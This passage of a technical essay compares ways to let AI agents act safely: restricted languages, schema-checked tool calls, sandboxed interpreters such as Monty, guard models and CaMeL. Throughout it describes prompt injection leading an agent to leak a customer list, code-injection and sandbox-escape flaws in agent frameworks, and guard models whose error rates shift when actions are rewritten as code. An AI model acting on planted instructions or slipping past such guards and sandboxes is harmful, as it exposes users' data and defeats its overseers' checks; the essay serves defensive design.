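Restricted languages work well when the model supplies a value or a selection. The invoice job also requires an action, which the developer has to write in ordinary code. This is manageable for a routine reminder but becomes tedious when the clerk keeps thinking of variations, such as a firmer message for customers who owe more than 10,000 pounds, because each one may need a change to the program.

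### How small languages grow

A developer could extend the language with a condition for the firmer message, a loop for one email per customer, and a `send_email` command. The language would then duplicate a good part of Python, with fewer people looking for its bugs. The planted instruction would also be dangerous again, because the model could choose a recipient.

According to its documentation, the Python library asteval began with "a desire for a simple expression evaluator" and became a procedural language for mathematical applications. It ran about four times slower than Python in preliminary tests. The documentation's assurance that asteval avoids "all of the exploits we know about" covers only known attacks, as a denylist does.

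Some additions to the arithmetic language are harmless. Version 2.13 of numexpr added rounding, floor division and several other operations, all of which take numbers and return numbers. If the arithmetic language included them, the argument that every expression ends in a number or an error would still hold. It would fail if the language allowed loops with no fixed limit, because an expression might then never finish. Access to the host program's objects is worse, since it can let an expression do things other than calculate.

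### Languages that models have not seen

Models have also been trained on far more Python than on a language that one company created for its invoices. The developer has to put a new language's rules and some examples into the prompt, which adds to the cost of every request, and the model may need extra replies to correct its mistakes.

In a language that resembles Python, a familiar expression may fail or mean something else. In numexpr, `and` and `or` cause an error, so the user has to write `&` and `|` instead. As in Python, these operators take effect before comparisons, so `amount > 1000 & days > 30` has to be written as `(amount > 1000) & (days > 30)`. The formula `sum(1)*(-1)` also fails, because numexpr requires a sum over an array to be the last operation.

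A wrong answer may go unnoticed, whereas an error at least gives the model a chance to try again. For example, people often write `3 ^ 2` for three squared, but in Python and numexpr `^` is bitwise XOR, so the result is 1. In an example in simpleeval's documentation, the same expression gives 9.

It is hard to say how much a restricted language reduces accuracy, because Wang et al., Patel et al. and Zheng et al. all tested code actions in ordinary Python. A strong model can probably learn a filter language from a few examples, but would have more difficulty with a language that has its own loops and functions.

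Many developers compromise by accepting a subset of Python. They use Python's standard parser, which reads a program without running it, and write their own evaluator, which handles only approved constructs. The model can write in a familiar style, but it will sometimes use a feature that the evaluator rejects. CaMeL, a defence that tracks data through a model's program, also uses a subset of Python, though one proposal would give it its own restricted language.

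## Structured tool calls

A restricted language lets the model supply a value or a selection, but doesn't let it send the reminders. Structured tool calls also let the model carry out actions, because each call runs a function the developer wrote.

### From schema to result

The developer first describes each function with a JSON schema, which states the fields a piece of JSON must have and the type of each one. In OpenAI's format, the definition of the invoice agent's email function could look like this:

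```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "send_email",
  "description": "Send a plain-text email to one customer.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to": {"type": "string", "description": "Customer's email address"},
      "body": {"type": "string", "description": "Text of the message"}
    },
    "required": ["to", "body"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
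  "strict": true
}
```

The line `"additionalProperties": false` bans any field that the schema doesn't list. When the model decides to send a reminder, its reply contains a call:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_57",
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": "{\"to\": \"accounts@hartley.example\", \"body\": \"Invoice 2081 is unpaid.\"}"
}
```

A model can get this format wrong. In an example from Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, a booking function needs the number 2 as its passenger count, but the model might write "two" or put the 2 in quotation marks. Some providers prevent such errors with constrained decoding. Their software turns the schema into a grammar and, before the model chooses each token, rules out every token that would break the grammar. Where the schema calls for a whole number, the model can write a digit but not a letter or a quotation mark.

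Anthropic's strict mode guarantees that a tool call's arguments follow the schema and that its name belongs to an available tool. Anthropic offered the feature in beta in November 2025, initially for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, according to its *Structured outputs*. OpenAI has a similar mode and recommends always using it, but developers can easily end up without it. If they leave out the `strict` setting, OpenAI's Responses interface tries to adapt the schema and falls back to best-effort output if it can't. The older Chat Completions interface enforces the schema only if they turn strict mode on.

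The framework then parses the call, checks it and passes it to the matching function. This last step, called dispatch, takes only a few lines of Python:

```python
TOOLS = {
    "get_invoices": get_invoices,
    "get_customer": get_customer,
    "send_email": send_email,
}

def dispatch(call):
    if call["name"] not in TOOLS:
        raise ValueError("unknown function")
    arguments = json.loads(call["arguments"])
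    check_schema(call["name"], arguments)
    return TOOLS[call["name"]](**arguments)
```

`json.loads`, Python's JSON parser, builds text, numbers and lists from the model's reply without running any of it. `check_schema` stands for an ordinary schema-checking library. The last line passes each field to the function as the argument of the same name.

The current Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs, although Anthropic promotes strict mode partly as a way to avoid validating and retrying calls. Validation is still useful because a server can't detect whether the model's provider used constrained decoding, and a schema can't establish that an email address belongs to a customer.

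Finally, the framework sends the function's result to the model, labelled with the `call_id`. If the function rejects an argument, such as a date in the wrong format, the specification recommends giving the model the error so that it can correct the call.

### What the design guarantees

The model can call only functions registered in the developer's table, and each function receives arguments of the declared shape. If the planted instruction led the model to call an unregistered file-deletion function, the dispatcher would not find the name and would stop with an error.

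This protection requires a fixed table. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes software that looked up tool names in public registries or local modules, where attackers could use similar names to make it load their own code. Two legitimate MCP servers may also both offer a tool called `search`, so the protocol's specification recommends that clients tell them apart, for example by adding a server identifier to each name.

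Neither guarantee means that the user wanted the call. An email that sends the customer list to a stranger fits the schema above, because its address and body are both text.

A narrower schema can rule out that email. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that their program already knows, and to use fixed lists of values where possible. OpenAI presents this as a way to make calls more reliable, but it also limits what an injected instruction can do. For example, a `send_reminder` function could accept only a customer number and a tone, either "polite" or "firm", and ordinary code could look up the address and write the message. The attacker could still trigger an unwanted reminder, but couldn't use this function to send the list anywhere.

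The clerk would lose some flexibility, because `send_reminder` would need a new version for each new kind of message. Every function also needs a schema, a description and its own checks. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, because models choose more accurately from a short list.

A text field can also contain code. Schema checks don't detect whether another part of the software will run that code, as happened in several products.

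### A parser that evaluated arguments

Some models write tool calls in their own text format, which the software running the model has to convert into structured data. vLLM's parser for Qwen3-Coder, a programming model, used Python's `eval` to convert some arguments, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026). An authenticated user could run code on the server by getting the model to include it in a tool call.

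The flaw, CVE-2025-9141, could be triggered only if the server had tool calling switched on, used the Qwen3-Coder parser, and received an argument whose type was missing from the schema or was one the parser didn't recognize. A complete schema with ordinary types would have avoided the dangerous code path.

`eval` ran during parsing, before any application could check the call or ask someone to approve it, so code in the call could run even if the function it named was harmless. Python's standard library includes `ast.literal_eval`, which reads numbers, text and lists without running code, so a parser doesn't need `eval` here.

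OSV gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8 and lists versions from 0.10.0 to before 0.10.1.1 as affected. Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141* dates the parser's introduction to July 2025 and the flaw's disclosure and patch to 20 August. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the impact as important instead of critical because an attacker needs valid login credentials.

### An expression as an argument

In Langroid, a Python agent framework, a vulnerability arose after the model's output had been parsed correctly. An agent called `LanceDocChatAgent` has the model fill in a query plan, which includes a field called `dataframe_calc` for a pandas calculation. The agent passed this field's contents to the pandas version of `eval`. MITRE's *Langroid has a Code Injection vulnerability in LanceDocChatAgent through vector_store* (2025) warns that an attacker might use this to run commands on the host. The flaw, CVE-2025-46725,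 affects versions before 0.53.15 and has a severity score of 8.1.

A schema check would not have helped, because the field requires text and the malicious calculation is text. Langroid version 0.53.15 cleans the input "to tackle the most common attack vectors", in MITRE's words, and its developers added warnings to the documentation.

Cleaning the input has the same weakness as `PALChain`'s filter. A related Langroid agent, `TableChatAgent`, also evaluated expressions written by the model, and Langroid had added a filter to block code injection. NVD's *CVE-2026-25481 Detail* describes a bypass of that filter, which Langroid fixed in version 0.59.32. In July 2026, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2581* reported another flaw in the same agent, caused by incomplete restrictions around `eval`, and gave it the maximum score of 10. Averlon's *CVE-2026-54769* says the flaw arises when the `full_eval` setting is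 on and lists 0.65.2 as the first fixed version.

A safer design would split the calculation into fields:

```json
{"operation": "average", "column": "amount", "status": "unpaid"}
```

The schema can restrict each field to a fixed list of values, and ordinary code can map those values to the matching pandas function. This is a small restricted language written in JSON. Like other such languages, it limits the model to the calculations the developer has planned for.

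When fields are too limiting, developers can use OpenAI's option to attach a grammar to a tool that takes free text. Constrained decoding then keeps the model's text within the grammar. A developer could use this to make the model write valid arithmetic or invoice filters, which would prevent many of the syntax errors that models make in unfamiliar languages. OpenAI warns that the text may still be wrong in meaning, and that complicated grammars work less reliably. The developer also still needs a safe evaluator for the text.

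### A tool that runs any command

Some registered tools are meant to run programs. MS-Agent, a framework from the model-sharing platform ModelScope, has a Shell tool that runs operating-system commands. The `check_safe` function first searches each command for forbidden patterns, but attackers can get past this denylist. According to CERT/CC, prompt injection can lead the agent to run unintended commands when it handles an attacker's content, for example while summarising a document.

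GCVE (2026) lists versions up to v1.6.0rc1 as affected by this flaw, CVE-2026-2256. VPN Central's *MS-Agent vulnerability could let attackers hijack AI agents and run system commands* reports that CERT/CC received no patch or statement from the vendor while coordinating the disclosure.

The design's two guarantees don't help when one of the tools is an unrestricted shell. The framework still runs only a registered function, and the function still receives text as declared, but that text can be a command to do anything the process has permission to do. An agent with 19 narrow tools and an unrestricted shell is as exposed as an agent with just the shell.

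Developers often deliberately add a tool that runs code. OpenAI's guide includes an example called `code_exec`, described as "Executes arbitrary Python code." Ma and colleagues at Apple added a code tool in MM-ToolSandBox because separate calls can be cumbersome for complicated tasks. They protected it with checks on the code, limits on file access and memory, and a time limit. A structured call to a code tool is a code action, so it needs the same protection as any other.

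A tool can also expose a shell unintentionally. The NSA's guidance describes open-source MCP agents in which simple tools executed unsanitised arguments, so attackers could run arbitrary commands through a legitimate interface. To find such flaws, a developer has to trace each text argument through the function that receives it and check whether it reaches an interpreter. This is feasible for a few short functions, and much easier than predicting every program a model might write.

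### Logging and approving individual calls

The framework has the complete call before dispatching it, so it can first record the call, compare it with a list of permissions or show it to a person. For the invoice agent, the company might let `get_invoices` and `get_customer` run automatically but ask the clerk to approve each `send_email`. The clerk would see the recipient and the message, and could refuse an email to a stranger.

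Model Context Protocol (2024), the first version of the protocol, recommended that a person be able to deny any tool call. The current version also recommends that clients log tool use and show users the arguments before a call, to prevent data from leaking through them. Clients must also not rely on a server's descriptions of how its tools behave unless they trust the server. Otherwise, a malicious server could avoid an approval prompt by describing a destructive tool as harmless.

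The protocol recommends human approval but cannot enforce it. The NSA found that some implementations don't support recording approvals as rules, and that many keep minimal logs or none. Once a user has approved a server, it can often change what it does without further approval.

People also get tired of approving things. A clerk who has to confirm 40 near-identical emails one at a time will probably stop reading them. Because each call has the same fields, the framework could instead show all 40 in one table, where an unfamiliar address would be easier to notice.

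A code action is harder to approve this way. The invoice program shown earlier contains `send_email(address, ...)`, but it fetches the addresses as it runs, so even a clerk who reads Python could not tell from the source code who would receive an email.

### When many tools become one

Replacing many tools with a single code tool saves a lot of prompt space, but it takes away some of this control. *DADL* (Dunkel, 2026) discusses the trade-off in detail. DADL is a format for describing web services to agents. A developer lists each service's operations in one file, and a shared program called the runtime carries them out. As with Cloudflare's MCP server, the model is given only `search` and `execute`, and acts by writing JavaScript. The public collection had 1,833 operations across 20 services in April 2026.

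Dunkel identifies three losses compared with ordinary MCP calls. The first concerns inspection. Software outside the runtime now receives a program instead of a typed call. It can still examine the program before it runs, but it has to analyse code rather than match fields against a schema. Approval prompts and logs built for separate calls also need changes to show the operations inside a program.

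Prompt injection also becomes a broader threat, because an injected instruction can make the model write a program that combines permitted operations in unexpected ways. An allowlist of tool names no longer helps, since the only names left are `search` and `execute`.

Finally, an outside application can no longer set permissions for individual operations. If the company's chat application asks for approval by tool name, the clerk can approve or refuse `execute`, but can't allow `get_customer` while blocking `send_email`. The runtime could offer each operation as a separate tool again, but that would bring back the long prompt.

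Dunkel moves the checks into the runtime. Each operation can have an access label, such as "read", "write", "admin" or "dangerous". The runtime finds the operations a program calls and checks each one against the user's role before sending the request, then records the result. In the invoice job, it would check every customer lookup and every email separately, just as it would with structured calls. A program can't gain access by hiding a dangerous operation inside a harmless-looking one, because the runtime checks the inner operation too.

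These rules are practical for large collections of tools. An organisation can review ten tools individually but not 1,500, whereas a rule that all employees may use "read" operations automatically covers new ones. The rules are only as reliable as the labels, which people write. DADL doesn't derive the labels from the type of web request, because a request that normally just retrieves data may do something drastic, such as resetting a cache. Dunkel also doesn't formally claim that the JavaScript sandbox is secure, and a program that escaped it could bypass the checks.

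### Automated guards and the form of a call

Some developers have a second model, called a guard, approve or block each action. Developers usually train and test these guards on structured calls. *TOOLROSETTA* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) examines whether guards still work when an agent writes the same action as code.

The recorded agent actions came from two existing collections: AgentDojo, which contains prompt injection attacks, and AgentHarm, which contains harmful requests from users. A program rewrote each JSON call as a Python call and as a shell command, then converted each new version back to confirm that the function and arguments had not changed. The user's request and the earlier conversation also stayed the same, so a guard's verdict should not have changed.

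The table shows how often guards blocked harmless actions from AgentDojo. The last two columns give the change in percentage points from JSON.

| Guard | False alarms, JSON | Change, Python | Change, shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +5.1 | +47.1 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +18.7 | +29.8 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +13.4 | +26.8 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +5.3 | +21.2 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 0.0 | +2.5 |
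| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first five are small models that specialise in guarding agents. Four of them raised far more false alarms for shell commands, while StepGuard hardly changed. Claude and Gemini are general-purpose frontier models that the researchers instructed to act as guards, and none of their error rates moved by more than 3.4 points across both collections.

The results for Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent are weaker evidence about real use because they were designed to judge plans or whole sequences of actions, and they performed poorly here even with JSON. TS-Guard is a fairer test because it judges single actions. The share of harmless actions it blocked rose from 7.8% to 29%. It also caught 6.6 points more of the unsafe actions, but its average accuracy across safe and unsafe actions fell from 90.3% to 82.9%. On the collection originally used as TS-Guard's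 own benchmark, its false alarm rate rose by 37.8 points.

Training on JSON can't be the whole explanation, since StepGuard was also trained on JSON. Its training data included different actions in the same context, which may have trained it to respond to what an action does. Demirkiran and Ernstberger note that five guards are too few to establish which property matters.

Most of the new errors were false alarms, so changing the format mainly made the specialised guards less usable. That can still harm security, because a company is likely to turn off a guard that blocks nearly a third of legitimate work.

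A parser of about 40 lines removed the problem by turning each command back into the original JSON call before the guard checked it. This worked because every rewritten action contained exactly one call with all its values written out. The invoice program uses a loop and fetches addresses as it runs, so no parser could recover its 40 emails from the source code alone. For the same reason, the stability of Claude and Gemini on single calls doesn't show how well they would judge whole programs.

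A guard inside the runtime could avoid this difficulty. It would receive each `send_email` call just before the call took effect, with the address filled in and in the JSON format that guards already handle. A log or an approval prompt at that point would receive the same information. But these checks cover everything the program does only if the program has no other way to reach files, the network or other programs.

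## Interpreters that start with no access

Capability security is a way of building software so that code can access only the resources it is given references to. Each reference, called a capability, both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. Knowing a resource's name is not enough to access it.

In standard Python, code that knows a file's name can pass it to `open` and rely on the process's ambient authority. In a capability design, the caller opens the file and passes the open file to the code. The code can read that file but has no function for opening other files by name.

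Capabilities would have protected the compiler in the confused deputy example, which overwrote a billing file because a user had named it as the output file. The user would have had to give the compiler a reference to the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file has no reference to pass.

A programming language can offer this protection only if programs can't forge references, open resources through globally available functions, or extract references that other objects hold privately. Python's `import` statement gives any code access to modules that open files and start programs. Python's inspection features, which made `PALChain`'s list of forbidden names impossible to complete, also let code reach an object's private references.

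To run Python safely, developers can either remove access from the full interpreter or write a new one that starts with no access.

### Removing access from full Python

Python used to include tools for the first approach. The `rexec` module ran code with a reduced set of built-in functions and modules, and the `Bastion` module wrapped an object so that code could reach only approved attributes. Python's maintainers disabled both in version 2.3, in 2003, because a redesign of classes had opened new ways around the restrictions and nobody had the time or interest to close them. Python 3 removed both modules.

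Victor Stinner, one of Python's core developers, tried again with pysandbox, which added protections inside CPython, the standard interpreter. He gave up the project in 2013 after about three years. *Running Untrusted Python Code* quotes him as concluding that "putting a sandbox in CPython is the wrong design", because there were too many ways to escape it. The protections also made the language hard to use, since they blocked basic operations such as deleting an entry from a dictionary.

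Smolagents, the Hugging Face library whose agents act by writing Python, goes further than these tools by replacing part of the interpreter. Its `LocalPythonExecutor` uses Python's parser to turn the model's program into a syntax tree, then evaluates each kind of node with its own function. For `total = price * 2`, it looks up `price` in its own table of variables, multiplies it by 2 and stores the result under `total`.

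According to Hugging Face's 2025 tutorial *Secure code execution*, the executor refuses any operation its developers have not defined. It permits only imports the developer has listed and stops a program that performs too many operations. Newer versions also have a time limit, 30 seconds by default.

These rules form an allowlist, but the values they apply to are ordinary Python objects inside the framework's process. When a developer permits a module, the program gets the real module, with everything its functions can do and every other module it refers to. Hugging Face's example was Pillow, an image-processing library. A program allowed to use Pillow can fill the disk by saving thousands of images.

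Two flaws from 2025 let code escape the executor:

- NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* describes a code injection flaw in version 1.14.0, in which an attacker could misuse permitted modules and functions to run any code on the host. Hugging Face fixed it in 1.17.0.
- OSV's *Sandbox escape in smolagents Local Python execution environment via dunder attributes* (2025) describes CVE-2025-9959, another code injection flaw, caused by incomplete checks on special attributes. An attacker needs prompt injection to exploit it. The fix is in 1.21.0.

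The second fix, for CVE-2025-9959, was apparently incomplete too. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Smolagents package* attributes a 2026 code injection flaw in the same executor to that incomplete fix and reports that the vendor did not respond to the disclosure. PT Security's *Hugging Face · Smolagents · CVE-2026-4963* had no information about a fixed version.

Hugging Face has become more direct about what its executor is for. The 2025 tutorial described it as an interpreter "designed for security", though "not watertight", and said the team had never seen it damage anything. The current reference page, *Python code executors*, states that the executor "is not a security sandbox" and tells developers to use a remote executor for untrusted code. Any code written by an agent that reads outsiders' text is untrusted.

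Remote execution also carries risk, because the framework has to read the results that come back. GitLab lists a 2025 flaw in which smolagents read data from its remote executor in Python's pickle format, which can run code when a program loads it. Smolagents now uses JSON by default, and Hugging Face advises developers to allow pickle only if they fully trust the remote environment.

### Monty

Monty, an interpreter for a subset of Python, takes the second approach. Pydantic, which makes a widely used Python library for checking data, released it in early 2026. Monty is written in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. According to Pydantic's *monty 0.0.21*, it contains no part of CPython and no C code.

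Monty uses the parser from Ruff, a tool for checking Python source code, and compiles the resulting syntax tree into bytecode. Bytecode is a list of simple instructions, such as adding two values or jumping to another line, which a loop written in Rust carries out. No instruction opens a file, reads a password from the environment, starts another program or connects to a network. Pydantic's *Security Model* distinguishes this from blocking such operations, since "the capability does not exist in the bytecode VM". The exceptions are the clock and a source of random numbers, which are available by default, though the developer can replace them or turn them off.

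Monty even supports `eval` and `exec`. They add no risk here, because the code they run has the same limits and lack of access as the program that called them.

Pydantic argues that the usual approach to sandboxing is backwards because it starts with a complete system, then restricts access to the network, files and system calls until the result seems safe enough. Any restriction the developer forgets leaves a security hole. Monty starts with no access, so forgetting a permission only causes an error, as with any allowlist.

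A program in Monty gains access only through what the host supplies. The host, here the agent framework that runs Monty, can supply functions, wrapped objects, modules and directories.

A wrapped object gives the sandbox a stand-in for a real one. In Pydantic's example, a program can read a bank account's owner and balance. It can call `withdraw` but not `close`, because the developer listed only `withdraw` as a permitted method. Monty keeps the real object in the host, whereas `Bastion`, which had a similar purpose, left it in the same interpreter as the untrusted code. If a permitted method returns another object, the call fails unless the developer has also written a rule for that object. This avoids the kind of leak that affected simpleeval.

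Monty's directory access follows the capability model closely. The host opens a directory once, and all of Monty's file operations work relative to that open directory, so a path containing `..` or a link cannot lead outside it. If someone renames the directory, the sandbox keeps using the original, even if a new directory appears at the old path. Pydantic chose this design because a program with write access can rename things inside its directory, so it could redirect any path that the host looked up again later.

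The host also limits memory and execution time. Monty rejects an expression that would create a string of a trillion characters before trying to allocate the memory, according to Pydantic's *Monty*. The time limit counts only the interpreter's own work, so a slow database query doesn't use it up. Developers have to set some limits themselves. For example, when Monty runs on the developer's machine, it has no default deadline for a worker that stops responding, and Pydantic advises setting one for untrusted code.

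When a program calls a host function, Monty pauses the program and passes the host the function's name and arguments. The host runs the real function and resumes the program with the result. While the program is paused, the host can save the interpreter's entire state as a string of bytes, called a snapshot, and load it later in another process.

### The invoice job in Monty

The invoice program shown earlier uses only loops, dictionaries, lists and calls to three functions. A developer could run it like this, using the interface that Pydantic (2026) documents for version 1.7.0:

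```python
tools = {
    "get_invoices": get_invoices,
    "get_customer": get_customer,
    "send_email": send_email,
}

time_limit = {"max_feed_duration_secs": 1}

with Monty(request_timeout=30) as workers:
    with workers.checkout(limits=time_limit) as session:
        step = session.feed_start(program, external_lookup=tools)
        while not isinstance(step, MontyComplete):
            if isinstance(step, FunctionSnapshot):
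                check_call(step.function_name, step.args)
            step = step.resume_auto()
```

`check_call` stands for the company's own rules and raises an error if a call breaks them. Each pass through the loop handles one pause. The program makes 81 calls: one for the invoices, 40 for customers and 40 for emails.

| Step in the program | What reaches the host | What the host decides |
|---|---|---|
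| First use of a tool's name | The name | Whether a function with that name exists |
| `get_invoices()` | The call | Which records and fields to return |
| Selecting and grouping invoices | Nothing | Nothing, beyond the limits already set |
| `get_customer(customer_id)` | One customer number | Whether to accept it, and how much of the record to return |
| `send_email(address, ...)` | The finished address and message | Whether to send, hold or refuse the email |
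| `print(...)` | The line of text | Whether to show it to the model |

If the program used a name the developer had not supplied, such as `delete_customer`, it would stop with an error. The host could also remove the note field from every invoice, so the planted instruction would never enter the sandbox and no program could print it for the model.

When the program calls `send_email`, the host receives the actual address and text of each message, which the program's source code does not show. To let the clerk approve all 40 emails together, the host could have `send_email` queue each message and return immediately, then show the clerk the whole queue when the program finishes.

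Snapshots are useful when an answer takes longer. If the program needed a manager's decision halfway through, the host could save it overnight and free the worker for other jobs. Pydantic says a snapshot is a few kilobytes, though one that held 400 invoices would be larger. Monty does not check where a snapshot came from. Since a snapshot includes resource limits and can request calls to the host, Pydantic tells developers to keep it in trusted storage or verify a signature before loading it.

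A resumed program can also repeat an action. Pydantic's *Worker execution (monty subprocess, monty-pool, Monty/AsyncMonty)* describes how this happens when a remote Monty server shuts down just as the host is returning a function's result. The host has already run the function, but the restored program makes the same call again. A customer could therefore get two reminders unless `send_email` detects the duplicate.

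Even an attacker who controls the whole program cannot read the database password, because the password is not in the sandbox and none of the three functions returns it. The attacker can call those functions in any order and with any arguments, much as with structured tool calls, and can misuse them faster with a loop. A limit on the number of pauses helps with this. With a limit of 100, the ordinary job would fit, but a program that tried to email thousands of people would stop early.

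### Missing language features

When Monty came out, it had no classes, no `match` statements and no `with` blocks, which programs use to open and close files. In dmpetrov's February 2026 Hacker News thread *Monty*, a commenter called it "absurd" to use a partial interpreter that would always lag behind CPython, and advised using the operating system to restrict CPython instead.

Willison (2026), in *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, replied that the gaps were "not actually a problem" for this purpose. Someone porting an existing program needs every feature it uses, but a model writing a new program can try again without classes after an error message shows that they are unsupported. Samuel Colvin, who created Monty, expressed surprise in an interview for Talk Python's *Monty* (2026) at how rarely models needed classes, and planned to add features according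 to what models tried to write.

Monty has since gained classes, `match` and `with`. As of late November 2026, Pydantic's *Limitations* still listed omissions including the `del` statement, generator functions (which produce values one at a time), custom exception types and many standard modules. Third-party packages do not work.

The reply is strongest for features that Monty rejects when it first reads the program, because nothing has run yet and the model can safely start again. It is weaker when the error comes later. If the invoice program sent 20 emails and then reached an unsupported function, a rewritten version might send those 20 again. Monty includes an optional type checker that can catch many such errors before the program starts, but it can't help when a feature behaves differently without causing an error. For example, a program can define a class whose objects count as false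 under some condition, but Monty ignores the definition and treats them all as true.

The lack of packages is a more serious gap. Monty cannot load pandas, which LangChain's data-table agents depended on. A developer could write host functions that call pandas, but would have to decide in advance which operations to offer. Pydantic's *Agent Sandboxes*, the page for a hosted version of Monty, recommends a container or virtual machine for agents that install packages, run build tools or work with a real file system.

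Pydantic's benchmark from October 2026 suggests that the subset is large enough for jobs that mainly combine tools. It comprised 5,276 runs of five applications with eight models, using either structured calls or code that ran in Monty. On long tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded 64% of the time with structured calls and 94% with code, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 83% to 100%. The weakest model, GPT-6 Luna, rose from 14% to 58%, and none of the eight did worse with code. However, Pydantic sells the hosted service and chose the applications. The benchmark also didn't test full Python, so it can't show how much the missing features affect success rates.

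Adding features to Monty is less dangerous than adding commands to a small language. A `match` statement lets a program compute in a new way but gives it no new access. Supporting it does add Rust code to the interpreter, and an error in that code could be serious.

### Bugs in the interpreter

A program in Monty has no instruction for opening a file, but this protects the host only while the interpreter works as designed. If a bug lets the program corrupt the interpreter's memory, an attacker may be able to make the process run machine code that is not part of Monty, which in capability terms means the program has forged a reference.

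In April 2026, Pydantic tested this in public by putting Monty on a server that held a secret and offering $5,000 to the first person who could read it. The server received about 1.5 million requests from around 650 internet addresses. In less than 48 hours, Owen Kwan of the security company Veria Labs found a way to run code on the server and read the secret.

Pydantic traced the escape to a use-after-free error, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Rust normally prevents this, but lets developers switch off some of its checks in blocks marked "unsafe". Monty's developers had used a few such blocks for speed and simplicity. The code in them relied on Monty's garbage collector, which releases unused memory, never to release an object still in use, but a bug in the collector sometimes caused it to do so. Version 0.0.16 fixed the flaw. A second researcher, Stanislav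 Fort of AISLE, found a weakness in the test server's virtual file system, but it was not enough to reveal the secret.

Pydantic's developers re-examined the unsafe blocks and wrote that they were confident no memory errors remained. They also cited the single escape in more than a million attacks as evidence of good design. The number of attacks is weak evidence, because most could have been simple or repetitive, and one skilled researcher needed only two days to escape. When Pydantic announced the next round, it wrote more cautiously that the attacks had not covered everything an attacker might try.

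That round began on 30 May with a $10,000 prize. Hugging Face and Prefect, which both run model-written code in Monty, funded part of it. Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results* reports that nobody escaped or read a secret, although participants found crashes and gaps in the resource limits. A third round, with a prize of up to $20,000, ran through August. It used a remote Monty server with "no second sandbox" behind the interpreter, according to Pydantic's *Hack Monty*. Pydantic's product page from November mentions the round but gives no result. By December, Pydantic was running a continuous bounty programme for security flaws.

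The months without a known escape are encouraging, but Monty changed a great deal during that time, and earlier participants never attacked the new features. Colvin has also said that before building a bytecode interpreter with Claude, "I didn't know what a bytecode interpreter was". The team tests Monty with random input and compares its results with CPython's. These tests find crashes and wrong answers, and would find some memory errors, but they cannot show that no errors remain.

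Pydantic labels version 1.7.0 of Monty, released on 24 November 2026, "Production/Stable". It had long described Monty as experimental and "not ready for prime time". The new label is Pydantic's own judgement, made about nine months after the first release.

A more useful change limited what an attacker gains by escaping the sandbox. Prefect had pointed out that when Monty runs inside the application, "a sandbox escape is a host compromise". Since the summer, Pydantic's Python package has run Monty in separate worker processes, which makes start-up somewhat slower. The workers start with no environment variables, so passwords stored in the application's environment variables are not in the workers' memory. A crash in a worker also does not bring down the application.

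A separate process is only a partial barrier, because Monty adds no container or virtual machine. Code that escaped into a local worker would normally have the file and network access of the worker's user account. An attacker who took over a worker might also see other people's later jobs, because by default Monty reuses each worker up to 1,000 times. Pydantic advises using a fresh worker for each session when users don't trust each other. Running Monty on a different machine keeps escaped code away from the agent's files, and developers can add operating-system isolation around Monty.

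### Bugs in the host's functions

Even a perfect interpreter does not sandbox the functions that the developer gives it. They run in the host process, with all of its access. A function that accepts any file path and returns the contents lets the model's program read every file the host can read. If `get_customer` pastes the customer number into an SQL command, a program in Monty can use it for SQL injection. Pydantic tells developers to check the arguments of host functions as they would any untrusted input.

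Like the compiler in the example, these functions are deputies, because each one uses the company's authority for a program that an outsider may have influenced. Keeping them few and short makes them easier to review, and the developer no longer has to review the model's programs in the same way.

Some misuse passes a sensible check. The company might let `send_email` write only to addresses in its customer database, which would stop the planted instruction from sending the customer list to a stranger. But the person who planted the instruction placed an order, so their address is in the database. A program could send the list there, and the call would pass because it uses an approved function, a known customer's address and ordinary text. To refuse it, the host would have to track which text came from other customers' records.

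The developer can avoid the problem in this job by supplying the narrower `send_reminder` function instead of `send_email`. The model's program can still filter the invoices, group them and skip customers who have already had a reminder, but it no longer controls any of the text sent outside the company.

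## Checking the program and its data before it acts

The invoice agent's job needs both `get_customer` and `send_email`, so its program can email the customer list to an attacker without leaving its sandbox. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that this kind of leak moves data from one permitted operation to another, and a sandbox does not control that movement.

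Some newer designs therefore finalize the program before the agent reads any outside text. Others restrict which data can be passed in each call, either with checks while the program runs or with a compiler beforehand.

### CaMeL's two models

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) introduces CaMeL, which fixes the program early and also tracks its data. The name stands for "capabilities for machine learning". Here, capabilities are tags attached to data, whereas in capability security they are references that grant access.

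In CaMeL, a privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program in a restricted subset of Python. This model never receives the tools' output. To read untrusted text, the program calls a quarantined model, which has no tools and must answer in a declared form, such as an email address. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and stores the results as variables.

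In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) traces the two models to a design he proposed in April 2023 and describes a flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues found in it. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. The quarantined model has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the notes cannot make it send anything. But the instruction can make it return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the program then sends the document to the attacker.

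CaMeL's interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it, and a value computed from other values inherits their restrictions. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that checks the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call. A policy for Bob's document could allow emails to known addresses and require the user's approval for any others.

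### The invoice job in CaMeL

For the clerk's routine request, the privileged model could write the same invoice program as before, which never shows a note to any model.

The harder case is a clerk who wants each reminder to answer the customer's note. In CaMeL, the privileged model can write even this program without seeing the notes:

```python
for inv in overdue:
    customer = get_customer(inv["customer_id"])
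    answer = query_quarantined_llm(
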